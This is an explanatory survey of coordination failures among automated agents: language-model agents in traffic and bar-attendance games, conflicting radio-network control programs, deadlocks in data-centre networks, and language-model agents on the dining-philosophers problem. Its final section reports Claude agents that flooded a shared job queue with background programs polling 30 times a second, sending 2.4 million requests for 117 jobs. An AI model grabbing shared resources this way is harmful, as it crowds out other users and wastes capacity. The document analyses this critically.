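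*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports very different results with 50 agents that all ran on GPT-5.4 mini. If *n* agents took a road, the trip lasted 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes, so an even split between the two roads gave everyone 60 minutes. Each agent saw its own choices and travel times from the past five days. The researchers varied only the daily message that all the agents received, and ran each version ten times for 60 rounds.

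| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) | Typical share on the busier road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 73% |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | 63% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 | 96% |

Without a message, about 99 per cent of the agents changed roads every round, much as ARPANET traffic had swung between two links. In one run, a 29–21 split became 2–48 in one step. Multiplicative weights would produce the same jump only if *a* were about 22, more than five times the stability threshold.

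The warning instead kept most agents on the crowded road, because they expected the others to switch to the recommended one. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any did, and all ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds. The system had settled far from a Nash equilibrium. Rosenthal's argument does not apply here because it assumes that agents switch when doing so would shorten their trip.

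When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times at round 31, nearly all the agents switched to the empty road and crowded it. The average trip then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes within 20 rounds. Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes with five agents warned, 71 with none and 95 with all. The warned agents avoided the quieter road while the others tended to choose it based on the travel times, so the two groups' errors partly cancelled out.

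The standstill depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but did not freeze completely. The GPT agents did not freeze completely either when the researchers switched on the model's reasoning mode. Adding the previous day's travel times to the plain tip raised the average trip from 64 minutes to 80, and all five groups oscillated. Such reports also caused wide swings in traffic under a simple written learning rule, which kept the roads nearly balanced without them.

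Human players did better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues tested 12 groups of 20 people, who stayed close to an even split whether they were given the travel times or the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The group's average was lower than with agents alone, but those who had delegated the choice to an agent experienced most of the remaining delay.

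### Sharing a fixed capacity

A related game replaces the two roads with a single resource that everyone wants but only some can use. The game comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's puzzle about the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two. The agents could not communicate, but they saw the number of requests in recent rounds.

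Over 43 runs, groups of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson compare this with agents that make requests at random, each with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Three such agents that share one unit overload it in 25.9 per cent of rounds, and four that share two units in 31.25 per cent. They suggest the models' higher rates arise because agents with the same history and similar reasoning tend to reach the same decision, which independent random choices avoid.

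The comparison is less fair to the models than it looks. Mori and Johnson told each agent to maximise its own payoff, which was +1 for requesting when there was room or holding back when there was an overload, and −1 otherwise. With three agents and one unit, in the equilibrium where all behave alike, each requests it half the time, which overloads the resource in half of all rounds. The smaller models' 53.8 per cent is therefore close to what the payoffs encourage. The larger models did worse, but other settings also varied between the runs, so model size may not be the cause.

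Language models do not always miss the target by so much. The 20 agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) could talk to one another, and attendance stayed only slightly above the bar's capacity, according to Mori and Johnson.

Random choice would also have done better than all four messages in Ezaki and colleagues' game, because 50 agents each tossing a coin would have averaged 60.8 minutes. A fair coin works for two identical roads with any number of agents, but agents sharing a fixed capacity need to know how many of them there are. Mori and Johnson's agents knew this only because the experimenters told them.

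## Mobile networks run by control programs from different suppliers

The agents in the route-choice experiments all picked from the same few options. The programs that run a mobile network instead adjust different controls for different purposes, and one program's setting can change the effect of another's.

A phone connects by radio to a base station, which serves an area called a cell. The base stations and their control software form the radio access network. Operators have usually bought all of it from one vendor, whose engineers could test its control functions together. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, suppliers and academics, writes specifications for open radio access networks (O-RAN), in which equipment and programs from different companies work together.

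The control programs run on two controllers, one for xApps, which react within 10 milliseconds to one second, and one for rApps, which take longer than a second. The programs are agents because they generally act without a person's approval when they decide which cell serves a phone, how much power a base station transmits or how it divides its capacity. Many are trained with machine learning, and *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) points out that vendors train their programs separately, so an operator can't count on the programs having learned to cooperate.

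A single program controlling the whole network would avoid the problem, but Brach del Prever and colleagues consider this impractical because a large network has too many possible states and actions. An operator could also refuse to install programs with opposing goals, but that would rule out some useful combinations. For example, the goals of maximising speed and saving energy are largely compatible when few people are using the network.

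### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN specifications distinguish three kinds of conflict. The examples come from Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*:

- In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter. One assigns a phone to a cell, and right afterwards another assigns it to a different cell. Only the later command has any lasting effect, so the first program may draw the wrong conclusion about what its decision achieved.
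- In an indirect conflict, the programs set different parameters that affect the same quantity. One tilts an antenna, while another changes the offset, a number that makes phones more or less likely to move to a neighbouring cell. Both shift the boundary where phones change cells, and it can swing back and forth as the programs react to each other.
- An implicit conflict comes from a side effect that nobody modelled. One program tries to improve service for a group of users while another tries to reduce handovers, the transfers of phones between cells. Each may disrupt the other's work in ways that are hard to trace.

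An implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once engineers work out how the parameters depend on each other. Until then, a controller can hardly prevent it. Adamczyk and Kliks propose that the controller detect direct conflicts by comparing each new command with those still in force. To detect indirect conflicts, it also needs a list of parameters that affect the same thing. To detect implicit ones, it has to wait until performance drops, then use counts to find which recent commands tend to precede such drops.

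### A cell that one program fills and another switches off

*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) includes two control programs that can clash: an energy saver that switches off underused cells and a load balancer that moves users between cells by changing handover offsets.

Suppose cells A and B cover the same area, and each can serve 100 users. A has 55 users and B has 15. The energy saver switches off any cell with fewer than 20 users if the other cell has room for its users. The load balancer moves up to ten users per turn toward an even split. Running alone, the energy saver would switch B off and leave all 70 users on A, while the load balancer would put 35 users on each cell in two turns.

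With both installed, the result depends on which acts first. If the energy saver does, it turns B off and the load balancer has nothing to balance. If the load balancer does, B ends up with 25 users, so the energy saver leaves it on. The system has two stable outcomes, like DISAGREE. But if both programs act on the same reading, the load balancer sends ten users to a cell that is shutting down. Brach del Prever and colleagues give this as an example of a conflict that operators can't tolerate.

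So far the conflict is indirect, because one program controls the power switch and the other the offsets. Now suppose the load balancer may also wake a sleeping cell when the other cell has more than 60 users. Both programs then control the switch, which makes the conflict direct:

| Turn | Users on A | Users on B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | off | |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | The load balancer woke B and moved ten users |
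| 2 | 70 | off | The energy saver found fewer than 20 users on B |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | The load balancer woke B again |
| 4 | 70 | off | The energy saver switched B off again |

The load balancer's rate-of-change limit contributes to this oscillation. If it could move 20 users at once, B would have enough users to stay on. Alternatively, after a cell wakes, the energy saver could wait until the load balancer has acted twice before putting the cell back to sleep, much as the gaming platform's repaired cluster manager delays its sleep commands. Either change stops the oscillation, but only by keeping B on, so the network saves no energy. Someone still has to decide whether balancing load or saving energy matters more when there are 70 users.

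### Conflicts on test networks

Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a direct conflict on Colosseum, a large radio-network emulator, with one base station and six users. The base station divided its capacity into 50 blocks and shared them among three slices, each reserved for one type of traffic. Two programs both set the number of blocks for the broadband slice, one to maximise speed and the other to save energy.

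When each program ran alone, the first gave the slice a median speed of about 4 Mb/s, and the second, an energy saver, kept the slice's allocation to about five blocks. When both ran, the allocation swung between their target values and neither program achieved its goal. The slice's speed was about half what it had been under the first program alone, and it used more blocks than under the energy saver alone.

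These programs were stand-ins for real controllers. Every 250 milliseconds, each set a random allocation near its own fixed average, regardless of what the other had done. The swings therefore came from the two programs overwriting each other's settings, not from feedback. Controllers that respond to measurements might settle on an intermediate allocation or cause wider swings.

PACIFISTA is also the name of the researchers' tool for predicting such conflicts before installation. It runs each program alone in a test network, records how often it chooses each setting and what performance results, and compares the records. Two programs with identical records score 0, and the maximum score is 1. The researchers compared one program with four others:

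| Compared with | Conflict score | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Program 2 | 0.21 | 16% |
| Program 3 | 0.35 | |
| Program 4 | 0.33 | |
| Program 5 | 0.59 | 32% |

An operator chooses the highest score it will accept. With a limit of 0.25, only program 2 could run alongside the first program, whereas a limit of 0.5 would also allow programs 3 and 4. The effect also depends on the type of traffic. Program 2 gave fewer blocks to broadband but more to a slice for urgent messages, and that slice's queue shrank by 84 per cent.

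The tool also compared three programs trained by reinforcement learning toward the same goal. Two divided capacity among slices, and one of these also controlled the order in which users were served. Those two produced similar speeds, with a score of 0.13. The third controlled only the order, and its speeds differed more from those of the program that controlled both, with a score of 0.27. Brach del Prever and colleagues conclude that programs with similar goals conflict little.

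That conclusion is too broad if conflict includes instability. The score measures how far two programs' choices differ when each runs alone, but not how strongly the programs react to each other. Two copies of one program would therefore score 0, yet the agents in the two-server example followed identical rules and oscillated indefinitely. The researchers left the effect of asynchronous actions to future work.

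*Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with a real base station and five ordinary phones. One program divided the cell's capacity among three slices, starting at 34, 33 and 33 per cent. About every four seconds, it took capacity from slices that were using less than half their starting share and gave some to slices that needed more. A second program guaranteed one phone in each slice 40 per cent of the whole cell's capacity.

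In 17 minutes, the researchers' detector logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts. The direct conflicts were guarantees larger than the slice's share, although the two programs were setting different parameters. The indirect conflicts were guarantees that together exceeded the cell's capacity, and the implicit conflicts were repeated changes to a slice's share.

The experiment made most of these conflicts unavoidable, because three guarantees of 40 per cent add up to 120 per cent and the first program never gave a slice more than 39 per cent. The counts therefore show that the detector worked, but not how often real programs would conflict. Sinha and colleagues also caution that varying traffic could have caused the 11 implicit cases, and that they did not measure harm to users. The slices' limits were also loose, and slices exceeded them in 39 per cent of readings during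 one part of the run.

The first program compares a slice's traffic with the slice's starting share rather than its current one, a precaution that would be useful elsewhere. Suppose a slice starts with 33 per cent of the cell and uses 15 per cent. That is less than half its share, so the program cuts it to about 25 per cent. If the program then compared 15 with 25, the slice would seem busy enough to get its old share back, and the next reading would trigger another cut. A single program could oscillate this way without any other agent.

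### Deciding whose command takes effect

Mobile networks had conflicts of this kind before O-RAN. Fourth-generation networks introduced self-organising functions, programs that let base stations tune their own settings. One function balanced load and another tried to make handovers reliable, and both affected where phones changed cells. Engineers first limited how far the load balancer could change the handover offset, then developed a way to calculate a suitable value. A more general design added a coordinator that resolved conflicts and guarded against drops in performance. The mobile industry's specifications have included standards for such coordination since Release 10.

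Adamczyk and Kliks argue that these solutions do not transfer directly to O-RAN. Each self-organising function acted on what its own base station could observe, whereas an O-RAN controller can observe every base station it manages. They therefore tested a coordinator inside that controller that gives one program priority when two conflict.

Their simulation had 19 base stations, 600 metres apart, and 380 moving users. A handover program adjusted how much stronger a neighbouring cell's signal had to be, and for how long, before a phone changed cells. A load balancer adjusted the offsets. The results below compare each choice of priority with no coordination:

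| Program with priority | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Handover program | Over 7% fewer handovers | More blocked calls, slightly higher load |
| Load balancer | Over 7% fewer blocked calls, users 0.7% more satisfied | More handovers and lost connections |

Adamczyk and Kliks prefer to give the handover program priority because that harms the other measures less. But giving either program priority helps some users at the expense of others, and a program that always has priority can't adapt when the operator's needs change.

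A coordinator can also choose a compromise. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated seven cells in which two programs disagreed about one base station's transmission power. An energy saver asked for 0.01 watts and a coverage program asked for 40. The coordinator chose among 21 settings from one request to the other, using this score:

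score = total speed − *w* × transmission power

Here *w* is the weight the operator gives to saving energy. The best setting depends on *w*, and more power can reduce total speed by interfering with neighbouring cells, so a fixed midpoint would be a poor substitute for this calculation.

The coordinator cannot try all 21 settings on the live network, so it predicts their scores with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. After each decision, it compares the prediction with the actual result and updates a running average of the error. If the average gets too large, the coordinator stops using the twin's predictions and returns to the setting with the best live result so far.

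Almohammedi and colleagues then introduced a tenfold (10-decibel) error in the twin's value for the neighbouring cells' power. A coordinator that always trusted the twin scored, on average, 11.19 points below the best possible setting. The coordinator that checked the twin's predictions scored only 0.55 points below it and kept total speed at about 64 Mb/s, compared with 53 Mb/s for the one that always trusted the twin.

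The test conditions favoured this method. The twin was accurate for the first ten decisions, which gave the coordinator a good setting to return to, and the best setting did not change afterwards. The researchers also chose the error threshold using the same runs on which they reported results. Both programs kept making the same requests throughout, so it's unclear how well the coordinator would work with learned programs that changed their behaviour after it overruled them.

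Some conflicts may not be worth resolving. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage* compares the expected harm of leaving a conflict alone with the burden of intervening plus the harm that would remain. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) puts a similar decision step between the software that detects conflicts and the software that resolves them.

### A proposal for AI agents that manage networks

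Radio programs are one case of a wider problem that Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*. They wrote it for a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, the sister organisation of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The document is a work in progress, not a standard. The IETF's copy, dated 10 June 2026, expires on 12 December unless the writers renew it, and they had not done so by early December.

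The draft identifies five sources of conflict. The writers' slides for the group's July meeting in Vienna, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, add where each kind usually becomes visible:

| Source | Example | Usually visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One goal keeps a cell's speed below 5 Mb/s and another requires more than 8 | By inspection |
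| Soft contradiction | One goal sets a minimum bandwidth and another a maximum cost, and nobody knows in advance whether both are possible | In operation |
| Action and ordering | Two agents change the same device, and the result depends on which goes first | By inspection |
| Impact | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature cancels the benefit | In operation |
| Goal against existing rule | An agent's plan meets a manual setting or built-in policy that can't negotiate | By inspection |

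Janz and colleagues consider the last column more important than the first when an operator chooses a remedy. Software can compare goals and plans before anyone acts on them, but some conflicts appear only when the network tries to satisfy every goal at once. In their draft, they say that such conflicts dominate live operation, but they give no measurements to support this.

In the draft's main example, an operator raises the capacity of a slice that needs fast responses. A radio program takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, and an admission program starts letting in more sessions. But the program that recalculates paths through the rest of the network needs seconds or minutes. Until it finishes, the neighbouring slice responds too slowly and some of its users get too low a data rate. Checking each request separately would not have revealed the conflict,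 because it comes from the programs' different speeds.

Janz and colleagues recommend combining three safeguards:

1. Fixed limits rule out unacceptable actions before any agent can propose them. In the example, each slice would have a guaranteed response time and a maximum share of radio capacity.
2. A decision mechanism chooses among the remaining actions. It might apply a priority rule, have the agents negotiate or, as in the example, weigh each slice's revenue and the penalties for poor service to produce one plan for both the extra capacity and the new sessions.
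3. A digital twin tries out the plan and rejects it if it causes harm. If an accepted plan still goes wrong on the live network, the system restores the last settings known to work and calls a person.

The draft does not test this combination or prove that agents governed by it would settle into a stable state. It acknowledges that a twin's value depends on its accuracy and that trials must finish before the network needs a decision. An xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds leaves very little time for trials. Janz and colleagues also list conflicts between the coordination mechanisms themselves as an open problem.

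One IETF proposal for AI agents that manage networks defines an interface for communication between agents but barely addresses conflicts between them. In a separate draft, Janz and colleagues recommend placing each agent inside a management domain, a unit that keeps the authoritative record of its part of the network and enforces its own rules. Agents within a domain would then answer to the same authority, but those in different domains would still need to negotiate or trade capacity in a market. They consider such a market reliable only when the services depend on one another in simple ways.

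## Deadlock in data-centre networks and among language-model agents

In a deadlock everything stops, whereas a network keeps running when two radio programs overwrite each other's settings. In one deadlock, agent 1 had reserved server A and was waiting for B, while agent 2 had reserved B and was waiting for A.

### The four conditions

Operating systems ran into this problem when they began to share one computer among many programs. In 1971, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

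1. Exclusive use: only one party can use a resource at a time.
2. Holding while waiting: a party keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. No forced release: nobody can take a resource from a party that hasn't finished with it.
4. Circular wait: the parties form a closed chain in which each waits for something that the next one holds.

Removing any one of the four conditions for deadlock prevents it. If both agents could use server B at once, agent 1 wouldn't have to wait. If each agent had to reserve both servers in a single request, neither could hold one while waiting for the other. If a supervisor could take A from agent 1, agent 2 would get both servers, finish its work and release them. And if both agents had to reserve A before B, whichever reserved A first would find B free.

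Most of these remedies have drawbacks. Designers often can't give up exclusive use, because two programs can't safely update the same file at once. Reserving everything in advance leaves resources idle. Forced release works well for a processor, whose state the system can save and restore, but it can waste the work done on a half-finished update.

A fixed order interrupts nobody's work, and Krishna (2020), in *Deadlocks*, a lecture at Georgia Tech, gives a short argument for why it is enough. Suppose every resource has a number, and a party may request only resources with higher numbers than those it already holds. In a circular wait, the first party holds resource *r*₁ and waits for *r*₂, the second holds *r*₂ and waits for *r*₃, and so on to the last, which holds *r*ₖ and waits for *r*₁. The rule would then require

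*r*₁ < *r*₂ < … < *r*ₖ < *r*₁

which is impossible. Unlike the safe gain for the load-balancing agents, this guarantee doesn't depend on how many parties there are or when they act.

Acquiring resources in a fixed order prevents deadlock only if every agent follows that order. In IBM's OS/360 operating system, the component that started jobs acquired memory, devices and data in a fixed order, but programs could still create a circular wait through commands that the order didn't cover. Coffman and colleagues therefore distinguish between building such a rule into the system, so that no program can break it, and asking programmers to follow it.

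### Networks that pause instead of dropping packets

An ordinary internet router discards packets when its memory is full, which is a kind of forced release. Some data-centre networks avoid discarding packets, which can lead to deadlock, as Microsoft found. *RDMA over Commodity Ethernet at Scale* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company introduced remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one computer read or write another's memory without using the other's processor. Receiving 40 gigabits per second (Gb/s) over TCP had taken 12 per cent of a 32-core server's processor time. In one service, 99 per cent of RDMA test messages completed a round trip within 90 microseconds, compared with 700 for TCP.

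But the network cards handled losses badly, restarting a message from its first packet whenever a packet was lost. In a test where a switch discarded one packet in 256, the link stayed fully busy but no 4-megabyte message, which took about 4,000 packets, got through. Microsoft had the supplier change the cards to resume from the lost packet, but Microsoft still relied on the network to avoid losses from full buffers.

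The network controlled traffic with pause messages. When a switch's buffer for incoming packets fills past a threshold, the switch pauses the neighbour that is sending them until the buffer has drained. If the neighbour's own buffer fills in the meantime, it pauses the switch behind it.

This design always satisfies three of the four conditions for deadlock. Two packets can't occupy the same buffer space, a packet keeps its space until the next switch has room, and no switch discards a packet to make room. The only missing condition is a circular wait, which Coffman and colleagues illustrate with cars on the four sides of a square, where every car needs the space ahead before it can give up its own.

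A stress test in a Microsoft test cluster produced a deadlock, although the company's engineers had believed that their layout ruled out such a circle. The switches were arranged in layers, and a packet climbed to a switch above both the sender and the receiver, then descended without climbing again. This gave the buffers a fixed order, with those on the way up before those on the way down.

The cause was a standard rule: when a switch doesn't know which port leads to a packet's destination, it copies the packet to every port except the one it came from. Each switch kept a server's hardware address for four hours, but kept the record of which port led to that address for only five minutes after the server's last packet. If a server failed, the switch soon had an address without a port, so it copied packets for that server to all its other ports, and some copies went back up to higher-level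 switches.

In a simplified version of the incident, two rack switches, R1 and R2, are both connected to two upper switches, U1 and U2:

1. Packets for a dead server under R2 arrive from R1 through U1. R2 sends copies to its other ports, including the one that leads up to U2.
2. Packets for a dead server under R1 arrive from R2 through U2. R1 sends copies to its other ports, including the one that leads up to U1.
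3. Other traffic congests R2, which pauses U1. U1 fills up and pauses R1.
4. R1 can't send its copies up to U1, so it pauses U2. U2 fills up and pauses R2.

R2 now waits for U2, U2 for R1, R1 for U1 and U1 for R2, even though pausing and copying each worked as designed. The deadlock persisted even when the engineers restarted all the servers. They fixed it by having switches discard RDMA packets for any server whose port they had no record of, which restored the order from up to down.

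### When a ring of full buffers locks up

A temporary routing loop can also cause deadlock. Microsoft's data centres used BGP internally, and switches rerouting around a failed link could briefly send packets in circles. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Deadlocks in Datacenter Networks*, point out that a deadlock from such a loop remains after the loop has gone.

A ring of switches that depend on each other's buffers doesn't always lock up. In one test, two switches sent packets back and forth over a 40 Gb/s link and discarded each packet after 16 hops. The switches deadlocked only when new packets entered at more than 5 Gb/s.

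A simple count explains the threshold. Let *n* be the number of links in the loop, *B* the capacity of each, *r* the rate at which new traffic enters, and *H* the hop limit. Each packet crosses a link *H* times before it disappears, so the traffic needs *rH* of link capacity, and the loop has *nB*. Buffers fill and the loop locks if

*r* > *nB* / *H*

With two directions of 40 Gb/s and a limit of 16, that gives 2 × 40 / 16 = 5.

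Other deadlocks were harder to predict. Hu and colleagues simulated four switches in a ring with two flows, each of which crossed part of it. Two of the links paused repeatedly, but traffic kept moving. Adding a third flow over just one of the links locked all four, and they stayed locked after every sender had stopped. Limiting the third flow to 2 Gb/s prevented the deadlock, but limiting it to 3 Gb/s did not. An analysis of average rates gave the first two flows 20 Gb/s each with or without the third, and the researchers knew of no method that could predict the threshold. A network with such a ring might therefore run well until a slight increase in one customer's traffic caused a deadlock.

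Designers can prevent the ring by dividing each switch's memory into numbered classes and moving a packet to a higher class at every hop. Krishna presents this as the same ordering rule applied to buffers. The scheme needs as many classes as the longest route has hops, but according to Hu and colleagues, ordinary switches with small buffers could support at most two classes without packet loss.

### How operators prevent it now

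Many operators keep the pauses and add a watchdog that can force a release. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* describes one that detects any pause longer than 200 milliseconds and breaks the deadlock by dropping packets. Microsoft had developed watchdogs for a related problem, the pause storm, in which one faulty network card continuously sends pause messages that spread from switch to switch. A single server once disrupted half of a customer's servers this way. *RDMA at Hyperscale* (Bai, 2023) lists the watchdog among the innovations that allowed RDMA to carry about 70 per cent of the traffic in Microsoft's cloud.

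Pausing was still the mainstream method in RDMA data centres in June 2026, according to *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026). NVIDIA uses it in networks that connect more than a million AI processors in total. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, report no sign of pause storms in over two years of operation. The networks' congestion control slows senders before pauses can spread, with a watchdog as a backup. This is a supplier's account of its own product and covers pause storms rather than deadlocks, but a network that rarely pauses has few chances to deadlock.

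Meta (2026) announced a new RDMA protocol, MetaRoCE, that takes the opposite approach by using no pause messages and resending only lost packets. A switch can always discard a packet, so full buffers can't block each other indefinitely. MetaRoCE kept about 86 per cent of its throughput when the network lost 1 per cent of packets, whereas Microsoft's original cards had delivered nothing at a loss rate of 0.4 per cent.

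OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a protocol that runs on the company's largest training clusters. A congested switch drops a packet's data and forwards only the header, and the receiver then requests the data again. OpenAI also stopped its switches from recalculating routes and has senders choose the whole path instead, which should prevent the temporary loops that Hu and colleagues warned about.

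### Five language models at a table

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the standard classroom example of deadlock in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, nobody can ever pick up a second.

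*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem. Each run used copies of a single model and lasted up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it held, or wait. An agent that held both forks ate and then released them automatically. The standard instructions included the problem's name, a warning about deadlock, and the goals of maximising the group's meals and sharing them fairly.

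In one version, all the agents chose at once, and if two wanted the same fork, the lower-numbered agent got it. In the other, they took turns and saw what the previous agent had done. The table shows how often each model deadlocked when the agents exchanged no messages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Runs of each version | Deadlocks, acting at once | Deadlocks, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
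| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Random choices | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

No model did better than random choice when all the agents acted at once, though GPT-5.2's result was not clearly different from random choice. Most of the other differences between neighbouring rows could also be due to chance.

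The benchmark defines deadlock more broadly than Coffman and colleagues do. It counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though an agent could put its fork down at the next step. It also counts runs that end before everyone has eaten enough. Most of Claude's failures when taking turns were of this second kind. Its agents chose to wait in about 36 per cent of their actions, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini's, and ran out of time.

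### Why copies of one model get stuck

At the start of a run, every agent is hungry, holds nothing and sees two free forks. If the same situation leads to the same reasoning, all five take the fork on the same side, and after one move each is waiting for a fork that its neighbour holds. If each agent tossed a coin to pick a side, the chance of this happening on the first move would be only 1 in 16.

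The best evidence for this explanation comes from a version whose instructions gave the rules but no goal. Gemini's agents deadlocked in all 20 runs and never ate a single meal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several other changes with Gemini, always with agents that acted at once:

| Change | Runs | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 87% (70–95) | 0.14 |
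| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% (70–97) | 0.27 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
| A fixed order for taking forks | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% (4–26) | 1.11 |

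Agents that exchange one round of messages probably fail for the same reason as agents that exchange none. They all announce their plans at once, and the plans can be identical. With three rounds, they can read each other's plans and change their own before acting. In that case, they did what they had announced about 76 per cent of the time. The discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model, which is a serious drawback for agents that control a fast process.

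The effect of group size is harder to explain. Ten agents that all reach left deadlock just as five do. If each agent independently took its left fork 98 per cent of the time, five would deadlock on their first move in about 90 per cent of runs, and ten in about 82 per cent. Gemini's fall to 10 per cent suggests that its agents varied their choices more than this and deadlocked after several attempts, or that they reasoned differently about a larger table. Llama's rate also fell, from 77 to 17 per cent, and the rate for random choices fell from 13 per cent to zero. Hasan and BusiReddyGari argue that a larger table has many more possible arrangements, of which the locked one is only one. This explanation fits the random agents well, but it gives little reason to expect large groups of similar agents to be safe elsewhere.

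The paper concludes that the protocol around the agents, not the model's capability, determines whether they coordinate. The protocol's effect is well supported for Gemini, the only model tested with most of the changes. Ruling out capability goes too far, since GPT-5.2 deadlocked much less often than Gemini under the same protocol, and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

All five models date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A more capable model might think of the strategies suggested in the prompts, such as waiting at random or proposing an order. But capability alone doesn't break the symmetry, because agents with identical inputs and no randomness still make identical moves. Deadlock could be less likely in real infrastructure than at the table if the agents have different jobs, since they are less likely to reach for the same thing at the same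 moment. But it could be harder to prevent if the agents come from different companies, because they may have no shared instructions in which to put a rule.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the system

Gemini's even-numbered agents were told to take the right fork first, and its odd-numbered agents the left. The five agents can deadlock only if they all take the fork on the same side first, so deadlock is impossible if they all obey. The experiment therefore tested whether the agents would obey, and they seem to have done so consistently, since every run produced 22 meals in 30 steps.

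The agents shared those meals very unevenly. On a scale where 1 means equal shares, the runs with a fixed order scored 0.41, the lowest of any version. One likely reason is that the simulator always gave a disputed fork to the agent with the lower number, so the same agents could lose every time. An ordering rule guarantees only that at least one agent can proceed, so some agents may never get a turn.

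Twenty runs without a deadlock are also weaker evidence than a proof, because the true failure rate could be as high as 16 per cent. In Coffman and colleagues' terms, a rule in a prompt is a convention. The program that hands out the forks could instead refuse any request made out of order. Agents could still ask for forks out of order but would not get them, so the proof would hold for any model.

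## Claude agents sharing a job queue and a server: Anthropic's experiments of 2026

DPBench's simulator allowed its agents only four moves, but an agent with its own computer can do much more, including write a program and leave it running. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on Claude, the company's family of language models, had this freedom but had to share a job queue, a server and a codebase.

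### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly started background programs that asked the system 30 times a second to take their jobs. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The mechanism resembles the internet's congestion collapse of 1986:

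| Step | Senders in 1986 | Agents on the job queue |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | More packets arrive than a link can carry | More jobs are waiting than the system can take |
| Reaction | Timers expire, and senders resend packets that are still waiting | Agents ask more often, to get their jobs through |
| Effect on others | The copies make every packet wait longer | Each agent's requests become a smaller share of the total |
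| Feedback | More timers expire | Agents that ask less often have a reason to speed up |

Anthropic reports the polling and its purpose but not how it built up, so the last two entries in the right-hand column are inferences.

The senders of 1986 were mistaking late packets for lost ones, and Jacobson's better timer helped both them and the network. Frequent polling, by contrast, may be in an agent's interest. If the system takes whichever request arrives when it has room, an agent that asks 30 times a second has far better odds than one that asks once, and an agent that backed off would lose out to the others. A waiting list would remove the incentive, because the system would take each agent's job in turn however often it asked. Fair queuing protects a network link in much the same way.

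It is also unclear how much harm the flood did. It was a true congestion collapse if the requests used bandwidth that the jobs needed, but if the system had room for only 117 jobs anyway, the agents wasted effort without losing any work. Anthropic doesn't give the system's capacity, the number of agents, the length of the run, the models or the number of runs. A single program polling 30 times a second would need 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, so the agents must have used many such programs or left them running for a long time. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the flood continued once fewer jobs were waiting, as it would in a metastable failure.

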